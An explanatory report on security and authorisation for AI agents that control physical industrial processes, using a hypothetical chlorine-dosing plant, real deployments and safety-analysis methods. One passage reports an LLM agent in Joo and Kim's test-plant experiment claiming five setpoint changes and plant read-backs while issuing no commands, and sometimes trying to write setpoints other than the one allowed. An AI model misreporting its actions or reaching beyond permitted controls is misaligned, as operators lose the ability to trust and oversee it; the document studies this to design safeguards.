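# Security and authorisation for AI agents controlling physical industrial processes

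## How an industrial process is controlled, and where an AI agent connects

Operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that monitors or controls physical equipment. It runs waterworks, refineries, power stations, assembly lines and the ventilation of large buildings. Fixed programs do most of the work, and human operators supervise them. An AI agent is software that uses a learned model to choose and carry out actions. So far, AI agents in OT mostly advise the operators, but in a few places they adjust the equipment themselves.

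Office security relies largely on checking who sent a command and whether that sender has permission. A command to a plant can pass both checks and still cause harm, because its safety also depends on the plant's physical state at that moment. For example, a command to open a steam valve may be routine when the vessel is cold but dangerous when it is hot, even though the message is identical. Identifying where further checks could go requires knowing what lies between the software and the machinery.

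### The control loop and its equipment

The basic unit of industrial control is the control loop. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes it as a sensor, a controller and an actuator working on a process. The sensor measures a physical property, such as the level in a tank. The controller compares the measurement with a target value, called the setpoint, and calculates a correction. The actuator, such as a valve, motor or breaker, applies the correction. The sensor then measures the new level, and the cycle repeats.

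Controllers usually calculate the correction by proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control, which adds three terms: one proportional to the present error, one to the accumulated error, and one to how fast the error is changing. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) notes that PID controllers dominate this layer of industrial control but depend on good tuning, which is hard when the process is complex or changes over time.

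A control system can run in open loop, where established settings determine the output without feedback from measurements of the result, or in manual mode, where people do all the controlling. Control loops can be nested, so that the output of one becomes the setpoint of another. Cycle times range from milliseconds to minutes.

The controller is commonly a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer that reads sensors and drives pumps, valves and motors in a fixed cycle. *PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a study of attacks on such controllers, describes one pass of the cycle, or scan, in which the PLC reads the sensor values, evaluates its logic using stored values and the operator's settings, and sends new commands to the actuators. An operator's setting is thus a stored number that the PLC uses in a later scan. Depending on the make of PLC, the number is identified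 by a name or only by a register address.

Operators usually work with the PLC through a human-machine interface (HMI), a screen that shows the state of the process and lets them change setpoints and other parameters. The HMI is connected to a supervisory system. For dispersed sites, such as pipelines or a water network, this is a SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) system, in which a control centre polls the field equipment at intervals, for example every 5 or 60 seconds, and sends out new setpoints as required. Within a single site, such as a refinery, it is a distributed control system (DCS), in which a supervisory controller sends setpoints to many local controllers. The measurements also go to a historian, a database that keeps the plant's past readings. Engineers change the PLC's program, as opposed to its settings, from a separate engineering workstation.

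Plants also have protections against bad settings. An interlock is a fixed rule in the control equipment that blocks or forces an action under specified conditions. A typical one stops a dosing pump when no water is flowing past it. An interlock often runs in the same PLC as the ordinary control program, so a fault in that PLC can disable both. A safety instrumented system (SIS) avoids this by using its own sensors, logic and actuators. Its only function is to bring the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a preset threshold, and engineers rate it by how reliably it acts when needed. NIST describes the SIS as often independent of the basic control system, and historically completely physically separate from it, though some modern designs let the two communicate. SISs are typical of chemical plants, refineries and nuclear processes, so a waterworks may not have one.

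Engineers sort this equipment into levels using the Purdue model, which Theodore J. Williams and an industry consortium at Purdue University developed in the 1990s. The version below comes from *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance that the US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote with eight partner agencies. The guidance also assigns uses of AI to these levels, with predictive models typically at levels 0 to 3 and language models at 4 and 5.

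| Level | Name | Typical equipment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Field devices | Sensors, pumps, valves |
| 1 | Local controllers | PLCs and similar remote units |
| 2 | Local supervision | HMIs, SCADA, DCS |
| 3 | Site-wide supervision | Historians, production management systems |
| 4 and 5 | Enterprise and business networks | Office computing, planning, company-wide data analysis |

Other versions put the physical process at level 0 and the sensors and actuators at level 1, so a level number is ambiguous unless the version is given. In every version, commands travel down and measurements travel up. A command written at a lower level passes through less equipment that could catch a mistake.

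### A dosing plant with fixed numbers

In a small, hypothetical chlorine dosing plant, water flows at 1,000 m³/h. The normal chlorine dose is 2 mg/L (2 g/m³), so the pump feeds 2 kg/h. The water then enters a fully mixed 500 m³ tank, where it stays for 30 minutes on average (500 m³ divided by 1,000 m³/h). The upper limit for chlorine at the tank outlet is 4 mg/L, which is also a hypothetical figure and not guidance for real plants. The pump can deliver up to 20 mg/L, or 20 kg/h at this flow. The example ignores the way chlorine decays and reacts as it passes through a real plant.

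The PLC reads a flow meter, multiplies the flow by the dose setpoint and runs the pump at the resulting rate. An analyser at the tank outlet sends the chlorine concentration to the HMI and the historian, but the PLC does not use this reading to correct the pump, so chlorine control is open-loop. Initially, the plant has no dose interlock or SIS.

The tank delays and smooths every change. Chlorine enters at a rate of flow times dose, and leaves at a rate of flow times outlet concentration. Write D for the dose, C for the outlet concentration and τ for the mean residence time of 30 minutes. Then

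dC/dt = (D − C) / τ

and after a sudden change of dose, starting from an outlet concentration C₀,

C(t) = D + (C₀ − D) · e^(−t/τ)

If the dose is raised from 2 to 3 mg/L, the outlet concentration reaches 2.63 mg/L after half an hour and 2.86 mg/L after an hour. From a normal start, a steady dose eventually pushes the outlet over the limit if, and only if, the dose is above 4 mg/L. The delay gives an operator time to catch a bad command, but it also means the outlet analyser is slow to show the command's effect.

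### Controllers that output numbers, and agents that read text

Bloor and colleagues describe a reinforcement-learning controller as a policy that maps numbers describing the state of the process, such as temperatures and concentrations, to numerical control inputs, such as a coolant flow or a valve position. Training adjusts the policy by trial and error, often in simulation, to minimise the expected sum of penalties over time. Engineers choose what to penalise, such as distance from a setpoint or energy use.

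*From Data to Valves* (2026) describes such a controller for heating and cooling equipment. Every 5 minutes it takes in 21 values, including temperatures, humidity, energy use and weather, and outputs one valve opening between 0 and 100%. The output may be badly wrong, but it is always a valve opening. In *Self-Optimizing Control of Continuous Processes Based on Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the process is a stirred-tank chemical reactor, and a conventional proportional-integral controller drives the valve towards the value that the learned function gives. The training reward penalises valve use and the distance of the reactant's concentration from its reference value, so a hazard that affects neither would not influence the training.

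An LLM agent is an agent built on a large language model, which takes in text and outputs text. *LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing* (2026) defines it by a loop of perception, reasoning and action, in which the model receives context from its environment, selects a tool, and repeats this until it reaches a goal. A tool is a function that the surrounding software runs when the model selects it, for example to read a sensor, search a maintenance log or write a setpoint.

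Two standards can carry such a call to a machine. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) gives language models a structured way to call external functions. OPC UA, a communication standard for industrial automation, lets other software read a machine's variables and call its functions. The PLC is at the bottom of the chain. *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes it as the node that collects field data and exposes control points to the systems above.

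To raise the dose slightly in the dosing plant, the model would produce a line of text that names the setpoint tool and the value 2.2. The agent's software would recognise the line as a tool call and send an OPC UA write to the PLC, which would replace its stored value of 2.0 with 2.2. At its next scan, the PLC would calculate a new rate, and the pump would go from 2 to 2.2 kg/h.

The model also writes descriptions of what it has done, and these can differ from the commands it issued. Joo and Kim (2026), in *Narrow and Deep*, let LLM agents change setpoints on a real air-handling test plant at the Korea Institute of Energy Research. In one run, the agent issued no command for 3 hours and 10 minutes while its responses reported five setpoint changes, four of them with values supposedly read back from the plant. A reinforcement-learning controller doesn't produce such reports. An operator watching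 an LLM agent has to check the PLC's record, because the agent's report is not evidence that anything in the plant changed.

The two kinds of agent also differ in speed and predictability. In *Large Language Models in the Loop*, a survey of LLMs in control systems, Du and Chan (2026) write that LLM decisions take seconds to minutes, compared with milliseconds for a fast inner loop. An LLM can also produce different outputs from identical prompts. Engineers who analyse numeric learned controllers usually assume that outputs stay within bounds and that a small change in input causes only a limited change in output, but neither assumption is guaranteed to hold for an LLM. Du and Chan therefore favour using the LLM as a slow supervisor that occasionally sets targets and constraints for a conventional controller, which runs the fast loop.

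In that arrangement, the last target stays in force until the next successful call. This is useful when the LLM fails to answer and the old target was sound. But if the LLM fails just after setting a bad target, the fast loop keeps the plant at that value.

### Four points of connection

An agent can connect to a plant by reading its data, advising an operator, changing setpoints or changing control logic. Each of these gives the agent more power to alter the physical process than the one before.

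An agent that only reads takes measurements from the historian, the supervisory system or the PLC. In the dosing plant, it would receive the flow, the pump rate and the outlet concentration without affecting the pump. This holds only if the connection itself is read-only. An OPC UA server can offer both variables to read and functions to call, so permissions or network controls must restrict the agent to reading, because instructing it not to change anything is not enough.

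An agent that only gives advice acts on the process through an operator. If it recommends a dose of 2.5 mg/L, the dose does not change until the operator enters that figure. But if operators habitually follow the agent's advice, it can in effect do whatever they are authorised to do at the HMI, which can be more than anyone would have authorised the agent to do directly. This safeguard therefore depends on how well operators can spot bad recommendations.

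An agent with permission to change setpoints acts without a person in between, but only through existing control loops. How far it can move the process depends heavily on which setpoints it can write to. For the dosing pump, it can set any dose from zero, which sends undisinfected water into the tank, to 20 mg/L, which is five times the outlet limit, unless the PLC rejects part of that range. Other setpoints have much less effect. On Joo and Kim's plant, the chamber temperature rose by only 0.15 to 0.2 °C for each degree added to the supply-air setpoint, with a time constant of about three hours. An agent may also try to change a setpoint other than the intended one. Joo and Kim's software allowed one setpoint per run without telling the agent which, and it refused 15 of 61 commands because they named a different one.

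A reinforcement-learning controller that outputs a valve opening connects one layer further down. Bloor and colleagues distinguish scheduling, which chooses the setpoints, from the regulatory control beneath it, which holds the process at those setpoints. A learned controller in the regulatory layer writes the actuator's target directly, and no controller below it corrects its errors. In the dosing plant, it would write the pump rate in kg/h. A rate of 2 kg/h gives the normal dose at the normal flow, but if the flow dropped to 400 m³/h and the pump stayed at 2 kg/h, the dose would rise to 5 mg/L, because the PLC would no longer be scaling the pump rate to the flow.

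The control logic is the PLC's program, and it determines what a setpoint does, which values the PLC accepts and which interlocks apply. An agent that can rewrite this logic can remove the rules that would have contained a bad setpoint. It can also drive every actuator that the PLC controls, and its changes remain after it disconnects. The agent cannot reach an SIS that has its own equipment unless it also has a path to reprogram that equipment.

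Writing control code is one of the better-supported uses of LLMs, as long as it is done offline. Du and Chan find that this use offers the strongest guarantees, because engineers can verify the finished program by established methods before it controls any equipment. Changing the program while the plant is running skips that verification. Many PLCs have a physical key switch for this reason, and NIST advises plants to leave it in the "Run" position except while someone is programming the device.

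Suppose an LLM agent writes a dose setpoint of 20 mg/L instead of 2.0. The agent's account is genuine and has permission to change this setpoint, the message is well formed, and the pump can deliver the dose. The PLC multiplies 20 mg/L by the flow and raises the pump to 20 kg/h. Within minutes, the water leaving the tank exceeds 4 mg/L. Nothing compared the command with the state of the tank. What must be true before a command from the agent may move the pump?

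## What AI systems control in plants today

In a few plants, learned software already moves valves or changes setpoints without a person approving each command. The safeguards are fairly simple. The controller has a narrow task, people set its limits, and the plant's existing protections stay in place. All of these controllers output numbers. The one LLM system with a detailed public account of its use in working plants only reads data and explains it. Most of the evidence comes from vendors and their customers, so the savings quoted below are their claims.

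### A distillation column in Japan

The best-documented case is a distillation column at Yokkaichi in Japan that purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. ENEOS Materials has owned it since April 2022, when it took over from JSR Corporation. Waste heat from elsewhere in the plant provides some of the column's heat, and steam provides the rest. Operators had to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, which was sponsored by Yokogawa, the maker of the reinforcement learning controller. Chai (2026), in *From Automation to Autonomy*, a Yokogawa slide presentation, says engineers had already failed to automate the job with fixed rules and with model predictive control, which uses a model of the process to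 plan its next moves.

Yokogawa's controller uses FKDPP (Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming), a reinforcement-learning algorithm the company developed with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology. The controller sets the positions of the two valves directly, without a PID loop in between.

The team gave the controller authority in steps. Engineers trained it in a simulator built from the plant's design information. They then checked its behaviour against live data and past operating records, including periods when problems had occurred, and asked veteran operators whether its instructions were satisfactory. Control Global reports that for six months operators reviewed the proposed valve settings and typed the ones they accepted into the DCS. The team connected the controller to the valves only after that. It ran them for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022, and Yokogawa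 (2022) states that people basically only had to monitor it.

The plant's own operators did that monitoring, and at first it made them nervous. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls that operators phoned several times during the 35 days to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. Control Global reports no manual takeover in that period, so evidently the calls did not lead to one. The operators could stop the controller, but they had trouble telling whether an unfamiliar move was good or bad.

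Other protections did not depend on their judgement. Rule-based limits constrained the controller's outputs, and the existing alarms, interlocks and other safety systems stayed active. Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, told a Yokogawa conference that "the AI model was never the only safety barrier". Plant staff say the controller works within 5% of the target level. None of these accounts gives the limits on the valves, so an outsider can't work out how far a bad output could push the column before an interlock acted.

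ENEOS Materials formally adopted the controller in March 2023, after almost a year of operation in which the outside temperature varied by about 40°C. By 2026 it had been in use for more than four years. Yokogawa (2023) claims a 40% cut in steam use and the associated CO₂ emissions. That figure is relative to manual control of the valves, so it may not apply to a column that already has a good automatic controller.

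Yokogawa's accounts of whether the controller changed are hard to reconcile. In 2023 the company said that the same model could stay in use even after engineers modified the plant during a maintenance shutdown. Its later customer story describes a new version of the model that started in April 2022 after a scheduled shutdown. If the later account is right, the 35-day trial tested a different controller from the one that ran for the following year.

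### A gas plant in Saudi Arabia

Yokogawa has since applied FKDPP to acid gas removal, a more hazardous process that uses a solvent, typically an amine solution, to strip carbon dioxide and highly toxic hydrogen sulphide out of natural gas. Yokogawa (2025) announced that several coordinated FKDPP agents now directly control this process at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant. As at Yokkaichi, engineers trained the agents in a simulator and evaluated them before connecting them to the plant's control system, whose safety functions remained in place. They introduced the agents in three phases, each covering more of the process.

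The company reports initial reductions of 10 to 15% in amine and steam use and about 5% in power use, and far less manual intervention, but a detailed evaluation was still under way at the time. It does not state which valves or setpoints the agents adjust, within what limits, or what would return the process to conventional control. Fadhili is good evidence that learned controllers are used in a process that can kill people, but there is little in the company's account to show how safely they run it.

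Companies can also announce a system before they install it. Chai's July 2026 slides include an "AI-driven control room" for the petrochemical company Borouge at Ruwais, in the United Arab Emirates, but describe it as a project the two companies are set to deliver.

### Operator-set limits, from data centres to drinking water

Google's data centres are an older example, with a fuller public description of the system's limits. In 2016 Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built a system that recommended cooling settings to operators. The operators found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and asked whether the system could achieve the same savings without manual work. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the next version, which applied its settings directly.

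Every five minutes, the system took readings from thousands of sensors, predicted how different actions would affect energy use, and discarded the actions it had low confidence in. It checked the rest against the operators' safety constraints. The chosen action then went from the cloud to the data centre, where the local control system checked it against its own constraints. A violation triggered an automatic switch to a neutral state, and operators could return to conventional rules at any time. Google also gave up some savings by restricting the system to a narrower operating range than it might have used. Gamble and Gao report average energy savings of about 30%, up from 12% at launch nine months earlier.

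It is unclear whether this was reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count it without a public primary source showing that the controller did not use a form of predictive control. The survey does count a later experiment by DeepMind, Google and the building-equipment company Trane. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo et al., 2022) reports energy savings of about 9% and 13% at two sites, which the survey identifies as a university campus and a mixed-use commercial building. These savings come from live experiments that compared the system with the existing control, not from a lasting rollout. Such field evidence is scarce in industry too. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026) found very few studies of real deployments in its area.

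The drinking-water plant in Drayton Valley, a Canadian town of about 8,000 people, is the closest real example to the invented dosing plant. It uses a reinforcement-learning system from the startup RL Core Technologies. Hemmadi (2025), in *The very boring ways AI is actually changing the world*, reports that the software continually adjusts the amount of treatment chemicals and how often the filters are washed. Operators set the ranges for these adjustments, and the software runs on servers at the plant. RL Core's *Drayton Valley Coagulant Dosing Agent* describes an agent that changes setpoints for coagulant, a chemical that makes fine particles clump together so that filters can catch them. Too little coagulant can harm water quality, but the agent as described there does not control the disinfectant.

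RL Core claims a 13% cut in chemical costs and a fall in the plant's average response time from 12 hours to 1 hour. It calls the second change a 95% improvement, but those figures give 92%. Alberta Municipalities' *AI Optimizes Drayton Valley's Water Operations* describes the project as a pilot. The project seems to have continued after the pilot, since a town manager describes it as part of normal operation in RL Core's June 2026 press release. *From Research to Reality*, by the Alberta AI institute Amii, reports that three water and wastewater facilities use the technology.

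The June 2026 release launched RLTune, which RLCore (as the company now writes its name) says keeps learning from the live plant and needs no simulator. Luo and colleagues' cooling agent learned offline instead, because exploring on a live building is expensive and unsafe. RLCore calls its method constrained and "safe-by-design", and operators can override it at any time. But a controller that keeps learning can later behave differently from how it did when operators approved it, so the safety case has to rely more on the limits around it.

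Fixed limits can block some mistaken commands. In a hypothetical dosing plant, a permitted range of 1.5 to 3 mg/L would reject a mistaken setpoint of 20 mg/L. But the range applies only to the setpoint, not to the actual dose. If the flow meter read twice the true flow, the PLC would double the pump rate, and an accepted setpoint of 3 mg/L would put 6 mg/L into the water.

### A language model that reads and explains

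GE Vernova, which makes gas turbines and their control systems, has installed an LLM assistant at two gas power plants. It helps engineers work out why a turbine tripped (shut down in an emergency). The turbine's control logic consists of tens of thousands of small function blocks connected by signals, and tracing a trip backwards through them can take a senior engineer hours. *Deploying a Control-Logic LLM Assistant in Air-Gapped Power Plants* (Fu and Gabriel, 2026) explains how the company built the assistant and why it abandoned two earlier prototypes that gave the models more to do.

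In the first prototype, a model that can read images reconstructed the control logic from a 6,979-page PDF, the format engineers usually used to exchange it. Results on individual pages looked plausible, but across the whole document only 51% of the connections and 36% of the equations it extracted were correct. Most pages were not diagrams, and the model could not follow connections from one page to the next. The team then asked the controls engineers where the PDF came from and learned that the engineering software could export the same logic as a structured file. Ordinary code turned that file into a graph of blocks and signals in under 10 seconds, whereas the model had taken 3.1 hours on four high-end processors.

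The second prototype had the structured graph, but an LLM agent decided how to search it, calling tools repeatedly until it judged that it had enough information. The engineers noticed that users' questions involved just eight operations, such as finding what feeds a signal or tracing a path between two blocks. They wrote a fixed procedure for each operation and compared this design with the agent on 40 questions, running each three times.

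| Measure | LLM agent plans the search | Fixed procedures |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-correctness score | 85% | 94% |
| Median response time | 14.2 s | 4.8 s |
| Response time, 95th percentile | 108.6 s | 12.7 s |
| Mean text processed per question | 24,000 tokens | 1,200 tokens |
| Overlap of retrieved items between runs (1 = identical) | 0.61 | 1.0 |

The correctness scores are the weakest part of this comparison, because another language model graded the answers and all the questions were about the surroundings of one alarm. The difference in repeatability does not depend on a grader. The agent retrieved different evidence when it was asked the same question on different runs, and it occasionally answered without retrieving any.

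In the installed version, simple rules classify a question where they can. Otherwise, the local LLM either picks one of the eight operations or marks the question as unsupported. Fixed code then finds the named block or signal, asks the user to choose if several match, and runs the search. The LLM explains the result in words but cannot alter the retrieved graph, which the engineer sees alongside the explanation. The explanation can still be wrong, which could mislead people responding to a trip.

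The assistant reads from the plant's alarm server and historian but cannot write to the control system. It also needs measurements to complete a diagnosis. When Fu and Gabriel replayed a real trip from October 2025, the graph listed the conditions that could have caused it, and historian data revealed the actual cause: the command to a valve fell from 100 to 40 while its measured position stayed near 97. They report no measured effect on operators' response times or plant availability.

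### Language models with a path to the machinery

Research prototypes give LLMs more authority. Yuchen Xia's 2026 University of Stuttgart dissertation, *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems*, describes an LLM that interacts with equipment through a digital twin, a computer model of the plant that is updated to match its current state. The twin gives the LLM a description of that state and functions to call. A user states a task, and the LLM plans the steps. Some research agents test their plans in simulation before carrying them out.

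Xia reports high rates of correct commands in prototypes and case studies, not in routine production. The user still chooses the task, and people must still intervene in safety-critical conditions. Xia lists this need for intervention as a limitation, along with the approach's dependence on an accurate digital twin of the plant. If the twin shows an open valve as closed, the LLM bases its plan on the wrong valve position.

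None of these sources documents an LLM agent with unsupervised write access to a hazardous process. The nearest case is Joo and Kim's experiment, but that was on an air-handling test plant. Plant owners rarely publish what they connect to their control systems, so such an agent may exist without a public record. Yokogawa already lets reinforcement learning move valves, but it presents generative AI as a way to help users sort through their data, according to Control Global's *AI algorithm helps optimize AGR, and save amine, steam and power*.

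Vendors intend to give AI more control. In a presentation, Chai describes a progression from AI that advises to AI that "decides & acts" under human oversight, and calls the latter the future of automation. Basetwo, a Toronto company whose software recommends temperatures and pressures to engineers at manufacturers such as Johnson & Johnson, told Hemmadi that it is working on direct control of equipment. Its chief operating officer said the software combines AI with physical laws because AI alone might suggest heating a boiler all the way up in a few minutes, which would make it explode.

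## Safety properties a physical process needs beyond software security

Information security has three standard goals. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read data, integrity means that nobody has improperly altered it, and availability means that data and systems are there when needed. CISA's guidance on AI in OT uses "security" for these properties, and "safety" only for functional safety, which concerns physical harm to people and property. Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on control and protection equipment working correctly.

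The dosing plant can meet all three security goals even with the mistaken 20 mg/L setpoint, because nobody has read secret data, the PLC stores the value the agent sent, and every system is running. Conversely, a thief could copy the plant's entire historian without changing the dose.

### Oldsmar, Florida

The best-known case of a dangerous setpoint comes from the water treatment plant in Oldsmar, Florida, which served about 15,000 customers. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022), an operator saw the cursor move on the control screen at 8:00 on 5 February 2021 and was not alarmed, because supervisors often logged in remotely. At 13:30 it moved again and raised the setpoint for sodium hydroxide (lye), a caustic chemical the plant adds to control acidity, from 100 to 11,100 parts per million. The operator immediately changed the setpoint back, before the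 control software raised an alarm.

Later statements cast doubt on the hack that officials had announced at the Oldsmar, Florida, water treatment plant. CyberScoop's *Did someone really hack into the Oldsmar, Florida, water treatment plant?* reports that the FBI said it could not confirm a targeted intrusion. Al Braithwaite, the city manager at the time, claimed that the FBI had found no evidence of outside access and that the employee who reported the change had probably caused it. He called the incident a "non-event" that was over in two minutes, according to Route Fifty's *Florida city water cyber incident allegedly caused by employee error* (2023).

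A typing error is plausible. Four days after the event, WaterISAC's *Considerations Regarding Oldsmar, Florida Water Treatment Plant Compromise* (2021) suggested that an authorised user might have meant to enter 110 or 111 and left the trailing zeros in place. The reported figure, 11,100, is 111 followed by two zeros. But the FBI's statement doesn't rule out an intrusion, and Braithwaite's account goes well beyond that statement. Idaho National Laboratory treats the event as an attack, but its report predates the FBI's statement.

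Whether an intruder or an employee's slip caused the change, the control system accepted a setpoint 111 times the normal one. Idaho National Laboratory explains that the plant treats brackish groundwater, whose chemistry varies, so operators could choose from a wide range of setpoints. Better passwords might have stopped an intruder, but they would not have prevented an employee's slip, and they would not stop an AI agent with a valid account from making the same mistake. A physical limit protects against all three. CISA's *Compromise of U.S. Water Treatment Facility* (2021), an advisory issued with other agencies, recommends such limits, for example a chemical pump too small to raise the pH to a dangerous level.

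Oldsmar also had time to correct the change, which officials said would have taken 24 to 36 hours to affect the drinking supply. KPBS (2021) quotes Braithwaite as saying there were pH alarms throughout the system.

### The safe set and the time to leave it

The safe set is the set of acceptable plant states, written as limits on measured or estimated quantities. In the dosing plant, chlorine at the tank outlet must not exceed 4 mg/L. It must also not fall below 1 mg/L (also a hypothetical limit), because the water would then be poorly disinfected. The first property the plant needs is to stay within these limits. Engineers have to choose the limits before a safety filter can enforce them mathematically.

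The second property is that any correction comes in time. The process safety time is the time from a failure or bad command to the hazardous event if nothing intervenes. Here the hazardous event is water above 4 mg/L leaving the tank. If the dose setpoint jumps from 2 to 20 mg/L, the outlet concentration after t minutes is

c(t) = 20 − 18 · e^(−t/30)

It reaches 4 mg/L when e^(−t/30) = 16/18, which gives t = 30 · ln(18/16) = 3.53 minutes, or 212 seconds.

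Within those 212 seconds, a person or a device must detect the overdose, decide to stop it and close a valve. Suppose the chlorine line's shut-off valve takes 20 seconds to close and the outlet analyser's readings arrive 60 seconds late. Chlorine at the outlet reaches 3 mg/L after 103 seconds, so an alarm set at that level sounds after 163 seconds. The PLC could instead raise an alarm on the pump rate, which jumps almost at once, so this example allows 5 seconds for that alarm.

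| Use of the 212 seconds | Alarm on outlet concentration | Alarm on pump rate |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 163 s | 5 s |
| Decision | 29 s | 187 s |
| Valve closure | 20 s | 20 s |

Twenty-nine seconds gives an operator very little time to notice an alarm, understand it and act. An LLM that takes a minute to decide would miss the deadline. The pump-rate alarm leaves about three minutes, but it would not detect an overdose caused by a chlorine solution stronger than the PLC assumes. The plant therefore needs both alarms. It also needs a margin, because real tanks mix unevenly and some water reaches the outlet early.

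The process safety time depends on the command and on the state of the plant. For a dose D above the limit L, and a starting outlet concentration C₀ below it, it is

τ · ln((D − C₀) / (D − L))

With the outlet already at 3 mg/L, a dose of 20 mg/L reaches the limit in 1.8 minutes. A dose of 5 mg/L from a normal start takes 33 minutes. Doubling the water flow halves all these times, because the water then spends an average of 15 minutes in the tank. Engineers who set a single deadline for all commands have to base it on the worst credible case.

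### Rates, sequences and measurements

Some equipment can tolerate a new value but not a sudden change to it. Heating a vessel too quickly, for example, can crack it even if the final temperature is acceptable. Capping the rate of change prevents this and also leaves more time to catch a mistake. If the PLC let the dose setpoint rise by at most 0.1 mg/L per minute, a mistaken write of 20 mg/L would take about 43 minutes to push the outlet over the limit. But with the same cap on decreases, correcting the setpoint from 20 back to 2 mg/L would take three hours, so an emergency cut has to be exempt.

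Commands must be safe in sequence as well as individually. *Inhalational Chlorine Injuries at Public Aquatic Venues* (Wilken, DiMaggio and colleagues, 2017) describes an incident at a Californian water park in June 2015. A swimming pool's recirculation pump was off for about 16 hours while a chemical controller fed about 81 gallons of chlorine solution and 2 gallons of hydrochloric acid into the pipe. With no water flowing to dilute them, the two chemicals reacted and produced chlorine gas. When staff switched the pump back on, normally a harmless action, the gas entered a pool with about 50 people in it, and 34 people became ill.

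The controller had an interlock to prevent feeding without flow, but it failed, and staff had turned off the overfeed alarm for reasons the investigators could not establish. Wilken and colleagues also found dosing with the pump off in all nine Californian incidents they examined, which made 155 people ill by their incident-by-incident count. A check on the restart command could have caught the danger in 2015 only with data on what had entered the pipe since the pump stopped.

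Checks like this depend on valid measurements, meaning ones that reflect the real state of the plant. In June 2021, a faulty valve at a water treatment plant in Oxford, Massachusetts, let about eight gallons of undiluted potassium hydroxide into a pipe. WaterWorld's *Mass. penalizes Aquarion Water Company for drinking water violation* (2022) reports that the plant's pH probe did not detect it, so no alarm sounded and the pumps kept running. The company learned of the problem from a customer who had developed a rash after showering in "slippery" water. The water's pH, normally 7 to 7.5, had reached 11 at one location. No one had tampered with the probe's data or sent a bad command.

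A working sensor can mislead too. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander, whose landing legs produced false touchdown signals as they unfolded. The software shut down the engines while the spacecraft was still 40 metres above the surface.

Measurements must also be fresh, meaning recent enough for the decision they inform. Du and Chan point out that an LLM bases its output on data from before it began computing. If an agent reads an outlet value of 2.0 mg/L just as the dose jumps to 20, and takes a minute to respond, the true value will have risen to 2.6 mg/L by the time its command arrives.

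### Recovering from a bad command

Software can often undo a mistake by restoring an earlier version of a file, but a plant's safety cannot rely on undoing an action afterwards. An operator can restore a setpoint just as easily, but that doesn't fix the water already dosed. If an operator in the dosing plant returns the dose from 20 to 2 mg/L after ten minutes, the outlet has already reached 7.1 mg/L and stays over the limit for another 28 minutes. About 580 m³ of over-chlorinated water leaves the tank. In Oxford, the company had to phone affected customers and flush the pipes. In a similar accident in Spencer, Massachusetts, in 2007, a malfunction put too much lye in the tap water, and the fire department took about 40 people to hospital with rashes or burns, according to CBS News.

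The plant needs a safe state that it can reach from whatever condition it is in. Switching everything off is not always safe. Closing the chlorine valve when the outlet is at 4 mg/L ends the overdose, but the concentration then falls to the lower limit of 1 mg/L in 42 minutes. Before then, the operators must restore a normal dose or stop the water from leaving the tank. *Introduction to STPA* (Thomas, 2020) lists both underdose and overdose as hazards for a pump that delivers opioid painkillers.

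The equipment that puts the process into a safe state must also keep working despite the original fault. Leveson and Thomas describe an aircraft design in which fans and valves were meant to clear smoke if a battery malfunctioned. When a battery did malfunction, the unit that powered them also shut down, so the valves could not move.

The last property is continued essential service. Closing the tank outlet would keep over-chlorinated water away from customers, but a long closure would leave homes and hospitals without water. If the agent fails, a better fallback is for the PLC to hold a dose of 2 mg/L on its own while the water keeps flowing. CISA's AI guidance recommends a way back to conventional automation or manual control for any process that uses AI. It also warns that operators who rely on AI may lose the skill to run the plant by hand, which would leave the plant without a working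 manual fallback.

### Finding the requirements with HAZOP and STPA

Engineers use structured methods to work out what these general properties require of a particular plant. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team goes through the design section by section and combines guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse" with quantities such as flow or pressure. For each deviation, the team looks for causes, consequences and existing protections. In the dosing plant, "more chlorine" would lead the team to consider the 20 mg/L setpoint and find that no interlock or SIS would block it.

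System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) treats accidents as the result of inadequate control, which can occur even when every component works as specified. Thomas divides it into four steps. Analysts first identify the losses they want to prevent and the system states, called hazards, that could lead to them. Second, they draw the control structure, showing who or what sends commands and what feedback they receive. Third, they identify unsafe control actions, and fourth, the scenarios that could cause those actions.

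For the dosing plant, the loss is illness among customers, and the hazard is outlet water with a concentration outside 1 to 4 mg/L. The operator supervises the agent, the agent sends setpoints to the PLC, and the PLC drives the pump. An analyst using STPA checks whether each command could be unsafe in any of four ways and turns each answer into a requirement.

| Kind of unsafe control action | Example for the dosing agent | Requirement |
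|---|---|---|
| Not given | A flow-meter fault halves the real dose, and the agent neither raises the setpoint nor alerts anyone | Correct the dose or alert the operator before the outlet falls to 1 mg/L |
| Given wrongly | The agent writes 20 mg/L instead of 2.0 | Never write a dose above 4 mg/L |
| Wrong time or order | The agent corrects a 20 mg/L dose after 5 minutes, when the outlet is already at 4.8 mg/L | Complete the correction within 3 minutes of the bad write |
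| Wrong duration | The agent stops dosing for maintenance and leaves it off for 30 minutes, and the outlet falls to 0.7 mg/L | Restore the dose within 20 minutes |

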